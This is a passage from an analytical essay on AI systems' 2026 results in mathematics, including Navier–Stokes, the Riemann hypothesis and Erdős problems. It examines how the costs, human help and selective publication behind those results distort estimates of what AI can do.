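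AI systems produced three major results on the Riemann hypothesis between August and November 2026. The last was a full proof, so readers can check in hindsight whether the earlier two marked a limit.

### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, with no molecules, and mathematicians wanted to know whether this idealization can break down. A fluid's viscosity, or internal friction, tends to even out its motion. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, despite this, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three-dimensional space can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without bound within a finite time.

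In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. The official wording accepts a proof either that the fluid always stays smooth (statements A and B) or that it can break down (C and D). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D, with a Lean version. In the solution, a smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion. A vortex forms that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, though its energy stays finite.

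### From a rumour to a proof in 88 hours

OpenAI says it had been training a new model since 28 August when, on 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They set the new model to work on all the Millennium problems still open and a few other important ones. The agents worked in groups whose members could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups received different versions of each problem. On Navier–Stokes, for example, some tried to prove that the fluid's motion stays smooth and others that it breaks down.

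The staff also set some "easier" problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a version with no outside force. This surprised the staff, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

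The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and had received such notes. It reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch. Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check the proof in Lean.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone telling the agents how to prove the theorem, but the staff kept deciding where to direct the effort. Under October's standard procedure, by contrast, one agent usually answered one prompt.

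### What the millions of dollars paid for

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars". In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates several million dollars, but the estimate appears right after the number of messages for all the problems together, so it is unclear whether he meant Navier–Stokes alone.

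OpenAI's token counts do separate the two. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the output tokens of the whole effort would cost $15 million at Astra's public price, which works out at $50 per million tokens. Applying that price to each part gives:

| | Messages | Output tokens | Cost at Astra's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 2.7 million | 130 billion | $6.5 million |
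| All other problems | 2.2 million | 170 billion | $8.5 million |
| Whole effort | 4.9 million | 300 billion | $15 million |

"Several million" fits the top row better than the bottom one. The comparison is inconclusive, because the new model had no public price and OpenAI's own expenses may be well below what it charges customers.

The table covers only what the agents wrote, although they also had to read the millions of messages they exchanged. OpenAI did not specify whether the 130 billion tokens include the 17 hours of formalization or the work of the groups that were trying to prove that the fluid stays smooth.

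The token count is at least consistent with the number of agents. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 41 tokens per second, close to the 50 that Rybin gives as typical. The Euler result would have been a sensation a year earlier. At 50 tokens per second, the 100 agents on that problem would have written about 900 million tokens in 50 hours, worth about $45,000, which is less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes figure.

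Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that a typical October result took 1 to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes effort took at least 6,500 times as many.

### The other Millennium problems

Six Millennium problems were open at the start of September, and OpenAI announced a solution to one, Navier–Stokes. More than half the tokens went to other problems. At Astra's price, the cost per success was $15 million if only Navier–Stokes counts, or $7.5 million if the Euler result counts too. OpenAI didn't name the other important problems or say how many easier ones it tried, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a success rate for the whole effort.

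The failures on the other five Millennium problems are weak evidence that the model couldn't solve them. The Euler solution took about 50 hours, so if all the groups started together, the model worked on those problems for roughly two days before OpenAI began moving agents away. Even if the five had split all of the remaining 170 billion tokens equally, each would have received 34 billion, about a quarter of what Navier–Stokes got. Moving the agents also censored the results in a way that is hard to interpret, because the staff withdrew effort from whatever looked least promising at the time.

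The Riemann hypothesis was one of the five, and AI solved it eleven weeks later. OpenAI's failure in September therefore did not show that the problem was beyond AI, though it may have been beyond the September model.

### How much earlier work the proof rested on

The 88 hours followed years of human work. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found how to build a singularity by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers. By 2023 they had a singularity for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force in their construction was too rough for the prize rules. The remaining step was to do the same with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story.

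The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. They had worked for almost a year with models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations with an outside force, but they had not solved the prize problem. Even a false rumour can be useful if it persuades a company that a problem is within reach, and Willison suggests that knowing of an unpublished solution might be enough to trigger millions of dollars of spending.

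Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and said he got no answer. OpenAI later wrote that neither its staff nor its agents saw the work before its release. The company said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but it considered this unlikely and noted that the proofs differ significantly.

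Outsiders can't check whether the drafts helped. If they did, the total effort includes part of a year's work by two mathematicians. Even if they didn't, the $6.5 million paid for the last step on a problem where people had already found the approach. Solving an equally famous problem could cost far more without earlier work like that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

### What the Riemann hypothesis asks

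Prime numbers become rarer in a fairly regular way as numbers get larger, and a formula predicts how many there are up to any number x. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how far the true count can differ from the prediction.

The size of the error in the estimated number of primes up to x depends on the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which the function equals zero. Mathematicians know that the zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip where the real part of the input is between 0 and 1. A zero with real part θ can make the estimate wrong by roughly x^θ. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these zeros have real part 1/2, which would put them on the centre line of the strip, called the critical line, and make the error as small as it can be.

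There are about 10^38 primes up to 10^40. Ignoring smaller factors, the hypothesis limits the error in that count to about 10^20.

Without a full proof, mathematicians can still show that some share of the zeros lies on the line, or that part of the strip contains none. Either result implies little about the other. If two thirds of the zeros are on the line, the rest could still be anywhere in the strip. Most zeros could also be off the line even if there were none near the edges of the strip.

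### August: a record on a $1,600 budget

In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude failed, but produced the new bound as a by-product.

Anthropic disclosed much more about this result than developers usually do. It took two sessions and 31 million output tokens, which would cost about $1,600 at Astra's price. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 4,000 times as many tokens. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account that Claude compiled from the logs, sorts the 60 subagents launched in the second session. Thirty were unsuccessful attempts on the hypothesis,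 including two that Sumner interrupted before they ran. Two supplied the core ideas, and 13 checked claims. The others mostly produced side results.

The main idea is short enough to follow. Claude used a matrix that a computer can calculate from the primes alone. Take a stretch of the strip with N zeros, of which d are distinct zeros on the critical line. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and q is the number of pairs. Each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue of the matrix (eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). Each off-line pair also accounts for at most one, although it uses up two zeros. If P is the number of positive eigenvalues, then

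P ≤ d + q and d + 2q ≤ N

and together these give

d ≥ 2P − N

A calculation with the primes showed that P is at least about three quarters of N, so at least half the zeros are on the line.

That was already a record. Sumner then wrote "Push it to 2/3", and a few hours later another subagent had a sharper inequality that reached 2/3. A small refinement brought the share to 67.2%. If Anthropic had stopped at 50% and published, readers would have seen a record that the same model could beat that night.

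The three descriptions of Sumner's part don't quite match. Anthropic's announcement describes it as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". The paper, whose listed author is Claude (2026), says Sumner "guided the investigation". The account compiled from the logs calls the human contribution "thin in content and decisive in direction", and adds that Sumner suggested starting points for three early attempts, all of which failed. All three descriptions are probably fair, but each gives a different idea of how much help the model needed.

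Anthropic wrote that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It was right about the techniques, but a reader could easily have taken the statement as a forecast about AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a resolution in the 2040s. Just before the proof, they still expected it around 2035, though many of them may not have updated their forecasts.

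### October: a result outside the standard procedure

The October proof by OpenAI's model excludes zeros with a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. In the example above, it limits the error in the count of primes to about 10^35, a far weaker bound than 10^20. Until then, nobody had been able to exclude zeros from more than a narrowing region near real parts 0 and 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the hypothesis's consequences follow from this weaker version.

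Like the Navier–Stokes solution, the proof built on recent human work. Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the proof drew on techniques that Alexander Dunn helped develop. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

OpenAI did not disclose how many agents or tokens it used for this exception to its standard procedure. If one agent found the proof in 100 hours, OpenAI could cheaply try the same on dozens of other famous problems. If it took another 10,000 agents and several million dollars, the result is probably close to the most that OpenAI could do at the time. The second case seems more likely, because a developer that makes an exception for one problem has presumably tried harder on it than on the rest, but that is a guess about motives.

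### November: the full proof

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and of its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, which play the same role for primes in arithmetic progressions as the zeta function does for all primes. A four-page note accompanied the proof, but there was no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version drafted with Claude had exceeded 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge chose not to publish it.

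The note is fairly open about who did what. Alpöge had the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion, about how long a certain chain of constructions should be. Alpöge also admits not having mastered large parts of the argument, and so can hardly have directed them step by step.

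According to the note, the work ran from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks. The first entry is a result OpenAI announced on 6 October, so Anthropic's proof built partly on a competitor's release.

The accounts by Mowshowitz and Maier give no figure for tokens, agents or money, but the length of the proof allows a rough guess at a minimum. If a line of Lean takes ten tokens and Claude wrote each of the 17 million lines once, that makes 170 million tokens, or $8,500 at Astra's price. The real total must be higher, perhaps vastly so, because this leaves out the reasoning and the discarded drafts, though a simple program may have generated some of the lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a check of a shortened proof from 25 November, which has only 76,000 lines. The proof shrank by more than 99% in five days, so its length is a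 poor measure of the effort behind it.

| Result on the Riemann hypothesis | Compute disclosed | Human guidance disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| August: at least 67.2% of zeros on the line | 31 million output tokens, with failed attempts listed | Short prompts from a non-mathematician |
| October: no zeros beyond 7/8 | Only that it was outside the standard procedure | None |
| November: full proof | None in the published accounts | A number theorist chose the approach, and Claude led near the end |

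Developers disclosed less as the results became more important. Of the three results, only August's came with enough detail for a reader to judge how hard the developer tried, and the budget was very small. The later results don't prove that August's model could have gone further with more money, but they show that its published record gave little indication of what AI would be able to do three months later.

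### Targets named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argued that the November proof differs from AI's earlier successes. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that until then it had been reasonable to wonder whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. But for three decades the Riemann hypothesis had been the challenge people most often named as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI, so it was chosen before anyone saw what AI could solve.

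This is a good argument about the choice of target. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of solving each of six famous problems. A developer that tries all six and announces whatever works has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95^6) of having a solution to announce. If only one of the six counts, the chance is 5%. Navier–Stokes had been on a public list since 2000, but in September OpenAI could have announced a solution to any of the six open problems on that list, and it concentrated on this one only after the Euler result. People had, however, singled out the Riemann hypothesis from the same list.

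Another advantage of a named target is that everyone can see it is still open, so readers know that every attempt before November 2026 had failed, though they don't know how many there were. For an obscure problem, they may not know that anyone tried.

Although the problem was named in advance, Anthropic did not tell the public in October that Alpöge and Claude were about to try it, and the public might never have heard about a failure. The known failures include Claude's 650 ideas in August and OpenAI's groups in September. Other companies may have tried too. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts will produce at least one proof about 63% of the time, and the method that succeeded would still be unlikely to solve the next problem.

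The cost is also unknown, and so is how much Alpöge's guidance helped. He was a junior fellow at Harvard before joining Anthropic and knows number theory deeply. A user without that knowledge might have led Claude to the same failed approaches as in August.

The argument also applies only to the target. In August the target was the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude did not resolve it. The session produced several results, and Anthropic announced the 67.2% bound because it was the most impressive.

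Yudkowsky concludes more broadly that the methods should generalize to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. The proof is weak evidence for this, though he may be right. Naming the problem in advance makes the result a fair sample, but it is still only one result. A better test would measure how often the same methods succeed, at a stated budget, on a list of other hard problems.

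### Models, compute, methods and people

Newer models, more compute, better methods and better human direction are all plausible explanations for the rapid progress. Several of these changed at once in almost every case, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

In August Astra had solved no Millennium problem, but OpenAI had not spent much on each. By September OpenAI had a stronger model and was spending millions. Over four days of the Navier–Stokes effort, it added agents, upgraded the model, supplied the Euler solution and shared ideas between groups. Any of these changes could have made the difference. The Euler result is more informative because about 100 agents were enough, which suggests that the new model mattered and not only the number of agents. However, OpenAI didn't report trying Astra on the same problem with as many agents.

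Anthropic's two August sessions come closest to a controlled comparison. Anthropic says the same person prompted the same research version of Claude in both. The first session ran about 1,000 short-lived agents and found nothing used in the final argument. The second ran about 60 agents, many of them for hours, with detailed written briefs, and produced the record. Organization seems to have mattered more than the number of agents, but there was only one session of each kind, and the second began with a list of 106 ideas to avoid.

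During the August session, Claude judged that the method it was using could not reach 100% of the zeros, and the November proof takes a different route. The progress between the two therefore came at least partly from a better method, not just from Anthropic spending more on the old one. It is harder to establish where the better method came from. Alpöge chose the starting point, Claude supplied the decisive idea, and OpenAI's October release came before the November proof. A newer version of Claude may also have helped, but the passages of Alpöge's note that Mowshowitz quotes don't name the version.

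Anthropic could separate some of these by swapping the prompts. It could give the August model the plan that Alpöge started from and the November model only Sumner's request to take a real stab at the problem, with the same token limit for both. A run with the August token budget would cost only about $1,600 at Astra's price, but a limit high enough for the November proof might cost far more. Both models would also need to have finished training before 20 November and have no internet access, since they might otherwise remember the proof or find it online.

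## How the choice of what to publish distorts the picture

When people name a target in advance, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis, a developer can't choose the problem to suit its system. It can still choose which model to use, which attempts to report, and which results to announce and when. Any of these choices can make AI look stronger or weaker than it is.

### Which problems

Many of AI's successes in mathematics come from one area. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* traces AI's greatest mathematical successes to questions posed by Paul Erdős. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers that used AI in mathematics, found that combinatorics, one of Erdős's main fields, had by far the most named open problems. An outsider who assumes that AI does equally well in the rest of mathematics will probably be too optimistic.

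Results on obscure problems distort the picture in a similar way. Thomas Bloom runs the website that collects the Erdős problems. He and Adamczewski say that mathematicians had forgotten many of the ones AI had solved, and that those solutions slightly modified well-known techniques. They name three clear exceptions, numbers 90, 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields.

Lists of open problems can also make AI look weaker, because a problem leaves the list when AI solves it. Suppose a model tries 700 open problems and solves 50, a success rate of 7%. If the same model is then tested on the 650 that are still open, it may solve almost none, because the list no longer includes the 50 it solved. Adamczewski and Bloom chose their test problems from those still open in August 2026, after AI had settled the three famous ones.

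To correct for either bias, a reader needs the full list of problems, the rule the developer used to choose them and the date it made the choice.

### Which model

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt each at the same 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none, so the five models together succeeded in 2 of 340 attempts, or 0.6%. If Adamczewski and Bloom had published only Astra's score, readers would have seen a success rate of 3%.

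The higher figure is the right one for estimating the limit of current AI, while the lower one is closer to what a mathematician would have got by picking one of the five models at random. Reporting only the best model's result therefore misleads readers about typical performance, but not about the limit.

Independent testers can usually test only the models that developers let them use, so their results can understate the limit even when they report everything. In September, OpenAI had a stronger model than Astra that nobody outside the company could run. Running each new model and its predecessors on the same problems would show how much of a result is due to the model.

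### Which attempt

After their main test, Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra more attempts at most of the problems, often with larger budgets. The number of conjectures it had solved at least once rose from two to five. The main test cost roughly $20,000, and all attempts together cost more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved conjecture.

The cheapest successful attempts at the five conjectures cost $47, $154, $363, $405 and $617, or $1,586 in total. A developer could have truthfully used the headline "AI solves five open Erdős problems for under $1,600", but it would have left out more than 99% of the spending. Readers know this only because Adamczewski and Bloom published the failures too.

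Some researchers report costs only for successes, which can hide failures. *h1* (2026), a paper on a theorem-proving system of the same name, does this for six Erdős problems. All 16 runs on problem 125 failed, so the paper gives no cost for it. The paper does report the failure, but a reader who looked only at the costs would miss what may have been the most expensive problem. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which tested another system on 33 open problems, instead gives the average cost per problem tried. That average is about $213, or about $7,000 in total, including any problems the system failed to solve.

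The 16 failures on problem 125 could also make AI look weaker than it is. All of them ended in timeout errors in the software that runs Lean, and an earlier system, AlphaProof Nexus, had already solved the problem. A reader who saw only "0 out of 16" might conclude that the mathematics was too hard for h1, when the cause may have been a technical fault. A log of every attempt and why it ended would prevent both mistakes.

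### The best of N

For test scores, a reader can estimate how much a developer gains by publishing only its best run. Suppose it runs a model N times, and the scores follow a bell curve. On average, the highest score will be above the mean by this many standard deviations:

E(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under it to the left of x. For the highest score to be x, one of the N runs must score x and the other N − 1 must score below it.

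| Number of runs | Best run, in standard deviations above the mean | Best score if the mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 67.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 72.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 76.2 |

The middle column shows the gap between showcase and typical performance. A developer that publishes 72.5 as the model's score is reporting a real run, but a customer who runs the test once should expect 60.

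The gap between the best score and the mean grows slowly with the number of runs. Going from 100 runs to 1,000 adds only 0.7 standard deviations, so a developer can't produce an arbitrarily high score by trying more often. Luck is a very poor explanation for a new score eight standard deviations above the old mean. The gap in points also depends on how much the scores vary. With a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 1,000 runs would be only 1.6 points above the mean.

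The calculation assumes that the runs differ only by luck. If the developer picks the best of 100 different versions of a model, some of the differences between their scores are real, and the winner will keep part of its lead on a second test. If half the variance is real, its expected score on that test is 60 plus half of 12.5, or about 66. The developer can therefore easily find out how much of the lead was luck by testing the winner again on new questions.

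The bell curve is a worse model for proofs than for scores. A score of 72.5 picked from 100 runs will probably fall on a second test. Picking a correct proof from 100 attempts doesn't make it any less correct, but it does lead readers to overestimate how often the system succeeds. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one success in N tries, 1 − (1 − p)^N, describes this effect better than the bell curve does.

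Costs tend to have long tails rather than follow a bell curve. If they follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 1.5, the cheapest of 100 successes will typically cost about a fortieth of the median. A developer that advertises its cheapest proof can therefore mislead readers far more than one that advertises its best test score.

### Which results get announced

In a post on 17 January 2026, Tao (2026) called the bias against disclosing negative results one of the biggest distortions in estimates of AI's success rate. He wrote that people who try an AI tool on an open problem without success have little reason to report it, and that when they do, fewer people share the report than would share a success. So even if every developer published its failures, someone who follows AI on social media would still mostly see successes.

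Published papers also overrepresent successes. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* counted 717 named open problems in the papers it reviewed. Of these, 103 were still open and 93 were partly resolved. If AI users fully resolved the other 521, the published success rate is about 73%. Researchers who report every outcome on Erdős problems find success rates of a few percent.

A rough calculation shows how strong the filter would have to be to explain this difference. Suppose AI fully solves 2% of the problems people try, and they write up every success but only a share w of the rest. The share of successes in the literature is then

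0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98w)

For this to equal 73%, w has to be about 0.8%, or roughly one failure in 130. The real filter is probably weaker, because the problems in papers are likely to be easier than the average Erdős problem. The 717 problems include 36 that were posed only in 2026, so nobody had had long to solve them.

What counts as a success also matters. Scientific American reported that by February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column in about four months. Mostly, the tools found solutions already in the literature. In at least two cases, a model produced a valid proof of something nobody had proved before, with little human input. In January, TechCrunch counted 11 recent solutions that credited AI, and Tao listed eight problems on which AI had made meaningful progress on its own, according to Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level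 Math Problems*. All of these figures count successes without giving the number of attempts.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that the editors of the community wiki tracking AI's work on Erdős problems select what to include and don't record how many problems people tried. It also warns that the wiki's entries mix full, partial, incorrect and unverified solutions. The wiki is useful for learning what AI has done, but nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

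### Sweeps that report every outcome

Tao's post recommended a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, who were recording both the successes and failures of leading models on open problems. Tao used their data to estimate that the true success rate on Erdős problems was "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open at the time, that would still mean roughly 6 to 12 solutions. He found this number impressive, but noted that the solved problems were overwhelmingly among the easiest and that the median Erdős problem was not yet within reach.

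The project's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, says that most of its attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro, which is now several generations old. The site marks a problem as "solved" based on the model's own claim. Reviewers then add labels such as "incorrect", "trivial", "known" (the model has reproduced an existing result), "technicality" (the answer fits the wording of the problem but misses its point) or "accepted". Even a complete record of attempts therefore needs checking before it can be used to calculate a success rate.

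Two later sweeps avoided most of this work by accepting only proofs in Lean. In one, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős problem statements that volunteers had by then written in Lean in one public collection. The other is the test by Adamczewski and Bloom, who also report the AlphaProof Nexus figures.

| Sweep | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 statements | 9 | 2.5% |
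| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt at up to $300 | 68 conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| Four other models, same conditions | 68 conjectures each | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 conjectures | 5 | 7.4% |

Even when Lean has verified a proof, people can disagree about whether the problem is solved. The nine statements that AlphaProof Nexus resolved belong to seven Erdős problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth is resolved depends on how one reads "density", and two are still open because the system settled only some parts or a variant.

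The similar rates of 2.5% and 2.9% don't show that the two systems are equally good. Volunteers determined the first list by choosing what to formalize, while Bloom picked the second for difficulty and interest. The 2.9% rate also comes from only 2 successes out of 68. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%, so an equally good system could easily have solved none or five.

Both sweeps may also understate what the models can do. A model that finds a correct argument still fails if it can't write that argument in Lean within the budget. This is a particular problem when the proof relies on known theorems that Mathlib doesn't yet include.

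### When to announce

Even a developer that reports every attempt can mislead readers by choosing when to stop. Suppose its system has a 2% chance of solving each problem. The developer tries one problem after another until it solves one, then announces "one success in n attempts". A reader who takes 1/n as the success rate will on average get

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

which is about 8% for p = 0.02, four times the true rate. The average is too high because the occasional lucky developer that succeeds on its first or second try reports a rate of 100% or 50%. The developer can avoid this bias by fixing the number of problems beforehand and trying them all, even after a success.

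Readers can also count a result twice if it is reported again later. OpenAI published its ten Astra results on 1 August. In September, in the week of the model's release, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Astra had produced new results in geometry, coding theory, group theory and other fields, the same fields as in the August batch. A casual reader could easily have counted them as a second set. Developers can help readers avoid such mistakes by stating when the attempt at each result started, when it succeeded and when they published it.

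### Results that developers hold back

A delay between success and publication makes AI look weaker than it is. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a post dated 21 September 2026, OpenAI said that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not list them. OpenAI also mentioned internal discussions about how to tell mathematicians about such rapid progress so that they could prepare.

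The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, was helping to decide how to release the results. OpenAI had approached some of the members about setting up a board, but they formed an independent, unpaid group instead. The manuscripts appeared on 6 October, 15 days after the announcement, but OpenAI did not release the model.

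On 21 September, a mathematician who relied on published proofs would have underestimated the number of problems the model had solved by more than 100. The announcement helped a little, but it didn't show which problems the model had solved, how hard they were, or how many it had failed on. The October release had 372 groups of results, including about 234 full solutions. Either the model had solved many more problems in two weeks, or the September figure left out the less notable ones.

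The delay here was short, and OpenAI disclosed it. In cryptography, developers have withheld results without setting a publication date. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the companies have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and have not named the affected algorithms.

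In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two cryptographic attacks in detail, one on the signature scheme HAWK and the other on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

If developers publish harmless attacks and withhold dangerous ones, the public record will omit the most serious results and understate what AI can do. A reader who took the HAWK attack for the limit of AI in cryptography would have been wrong by December at the latest, but could not have known it before that month's announcements.

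Outsiders can still learn something from what the companies do. Both are replacing the cryptography in their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. That is expensive, so they presumably take the weaknesses seriously. The government's statements are harder to interpret. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat, but the same day three agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

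Secrecy can also make AI look stronger than it is, because outsiders can't check whether a withheld result is correct or as important as the developer suggests. In this case, the government has confirmed that the companies disclosed discoveries, so the discoveries are very unlikely to be pure invention.

A developer can prove that it had a result by a certain date without revealing the result at the time. It runs the file containing the result through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and publishes only the code. Finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible, so when the developer releases the original, anyone can confirm that it existed when the code was published. This works for proofs as well as attacks, though it would not reveal results that a developer never publishes.

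### A study that found no bias in reporting costs

Researchers sometimes publish results that are unflattering to AI. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) collected 2,507 comparisons between computational methods from 268 scientific papers. In 1,122 of them, a neural network replaced an older technique, such as a statistical model or a physics simulation. In 19% of these replacements, the neural network cost more and performed no better.

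Only 435 of the 1,122 comparisons included a figure for the amount of computing required. Manso and colleagues were concerned that authors might report this figure mainly when AI appeared to need little computing. They checked whether papers were more likely to include it when the neural network had outperformed the older method, and found no sign of a link (p = 0.81). If there were no link, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 81% of the time.

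That is good evidence that authors did not hide costs when AI performed badly. But the test did not cover the original concern, that they hide costs when AI is expensive. The paper's tables allow a rough check. Authors reported a cost figure in about 50% of the comparisons where AI cost the same or less, and in about 33% of those where it cost more.

Part of this difference arises because authors give costs more often when they compare AI with simulations (46%) than with statistical methods (36%), and AI is usually cheaper than a simulation. That alone would produce a difference of about 6 percentage points, but the actual difference is 17. Selective reporting may explain some of the rest. It is hard to be sure because many of the comparisons come from the same papers, so a few papers with unusual reporting could have a large effect.

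Manso and colleagues also excluded papers that gave no indication of cost, even in words, so their data omit authors who kept quiet about an embarrassing cost. The data also omit unpublished experiments and the unsuccessful runs behind published ones. A researcher who tried fifty versions of a neural network and reported only the best would look fully open in this test if the paper gave that version's running time.

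## Tests whose problems are fixed in advance

When the organizers of a test choose the problems and publish every entrant's results, a developer cannot pick problems that suit its system or hide its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom name five weaknesses in the evidence from announced solutions: unreported failures, unreported costs, unknown human help, overlap with the literature, and no comparison of models on the same problems. They argue that a benchmark run under controlled conditions addresses all but the overlap with the literature.

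If entrants run their own systems in private, a fixed list of problems doesn't stop them from spending very different amounts, getting help from mathematicians or submitting the best of many answers. They can also choose which system to enter, and hide that they took part if it does badly.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

A dispute of this kind arose in July 2025 over the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six new problems. OpenAI reported that a general-purpose reasoning model had scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, and Google DeepMind reported the same score for its system. The Olympiad's organizers said that a correct proof is valid whoever writes it, but that they could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computation they used and whether humans were involved.

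Tao explained at the time that the methods affect what a score measures. If a team leader submits only the best of six students' solutions, and silently withdraws the team when none is good enough, the score no longer measures what one student can do.

Since then, a group of mathematicians has built a test in which the organizers run the AI systems themselves. Its first version, in February 2026, still had most of the Olympiad's weaknesses.

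### Ten unpublished questions

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) is a test made up of ten research questions whose answers the organizers had found but not published. Most are lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one, and each has a proof of about five pages or less. The organizers posted the questions with encrypted answers on 5 February and released the answers late on 13 February.

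About 20 questions were tried on AI systems before these ten were chosen, partly to find the boundary between what the systems could and couldn't do. The ten are therefore not a random sample of lemmas, and a score on them isn't quite a success rate for research questions in general.

Just before the release, the organizers gave the problems to two public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. They used two prompts, one of which told the model not to search the web, and did not help the models or ask follow-up questions. The models solved two of the ten, numbers 9 and 10.

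Even this score includes some selection, because the organizers judged the best answer they had to each problem. Some of the other answers to problem 9 were wrong, so a user who asked one model once per problem could easily have gotten only one correct answer.

Keeping the answers secret didn't rule out overlap with the literature either. Problem 9 is a variant of a theorem its author had published in 2024. Tamara Kolda, who contributed problem 10, found the AI solution better than the human one, but then traced its main idea to an earlier paper the models had not cited. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, she recalls becoming suspicious only because the two models' solutions were so similar. Overlap doesn't guarantee success, though. A sketch of the answer to problem 1 had been on its author's website for some time, and the models still failed to turn it into a proof.

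### What the companies claimed

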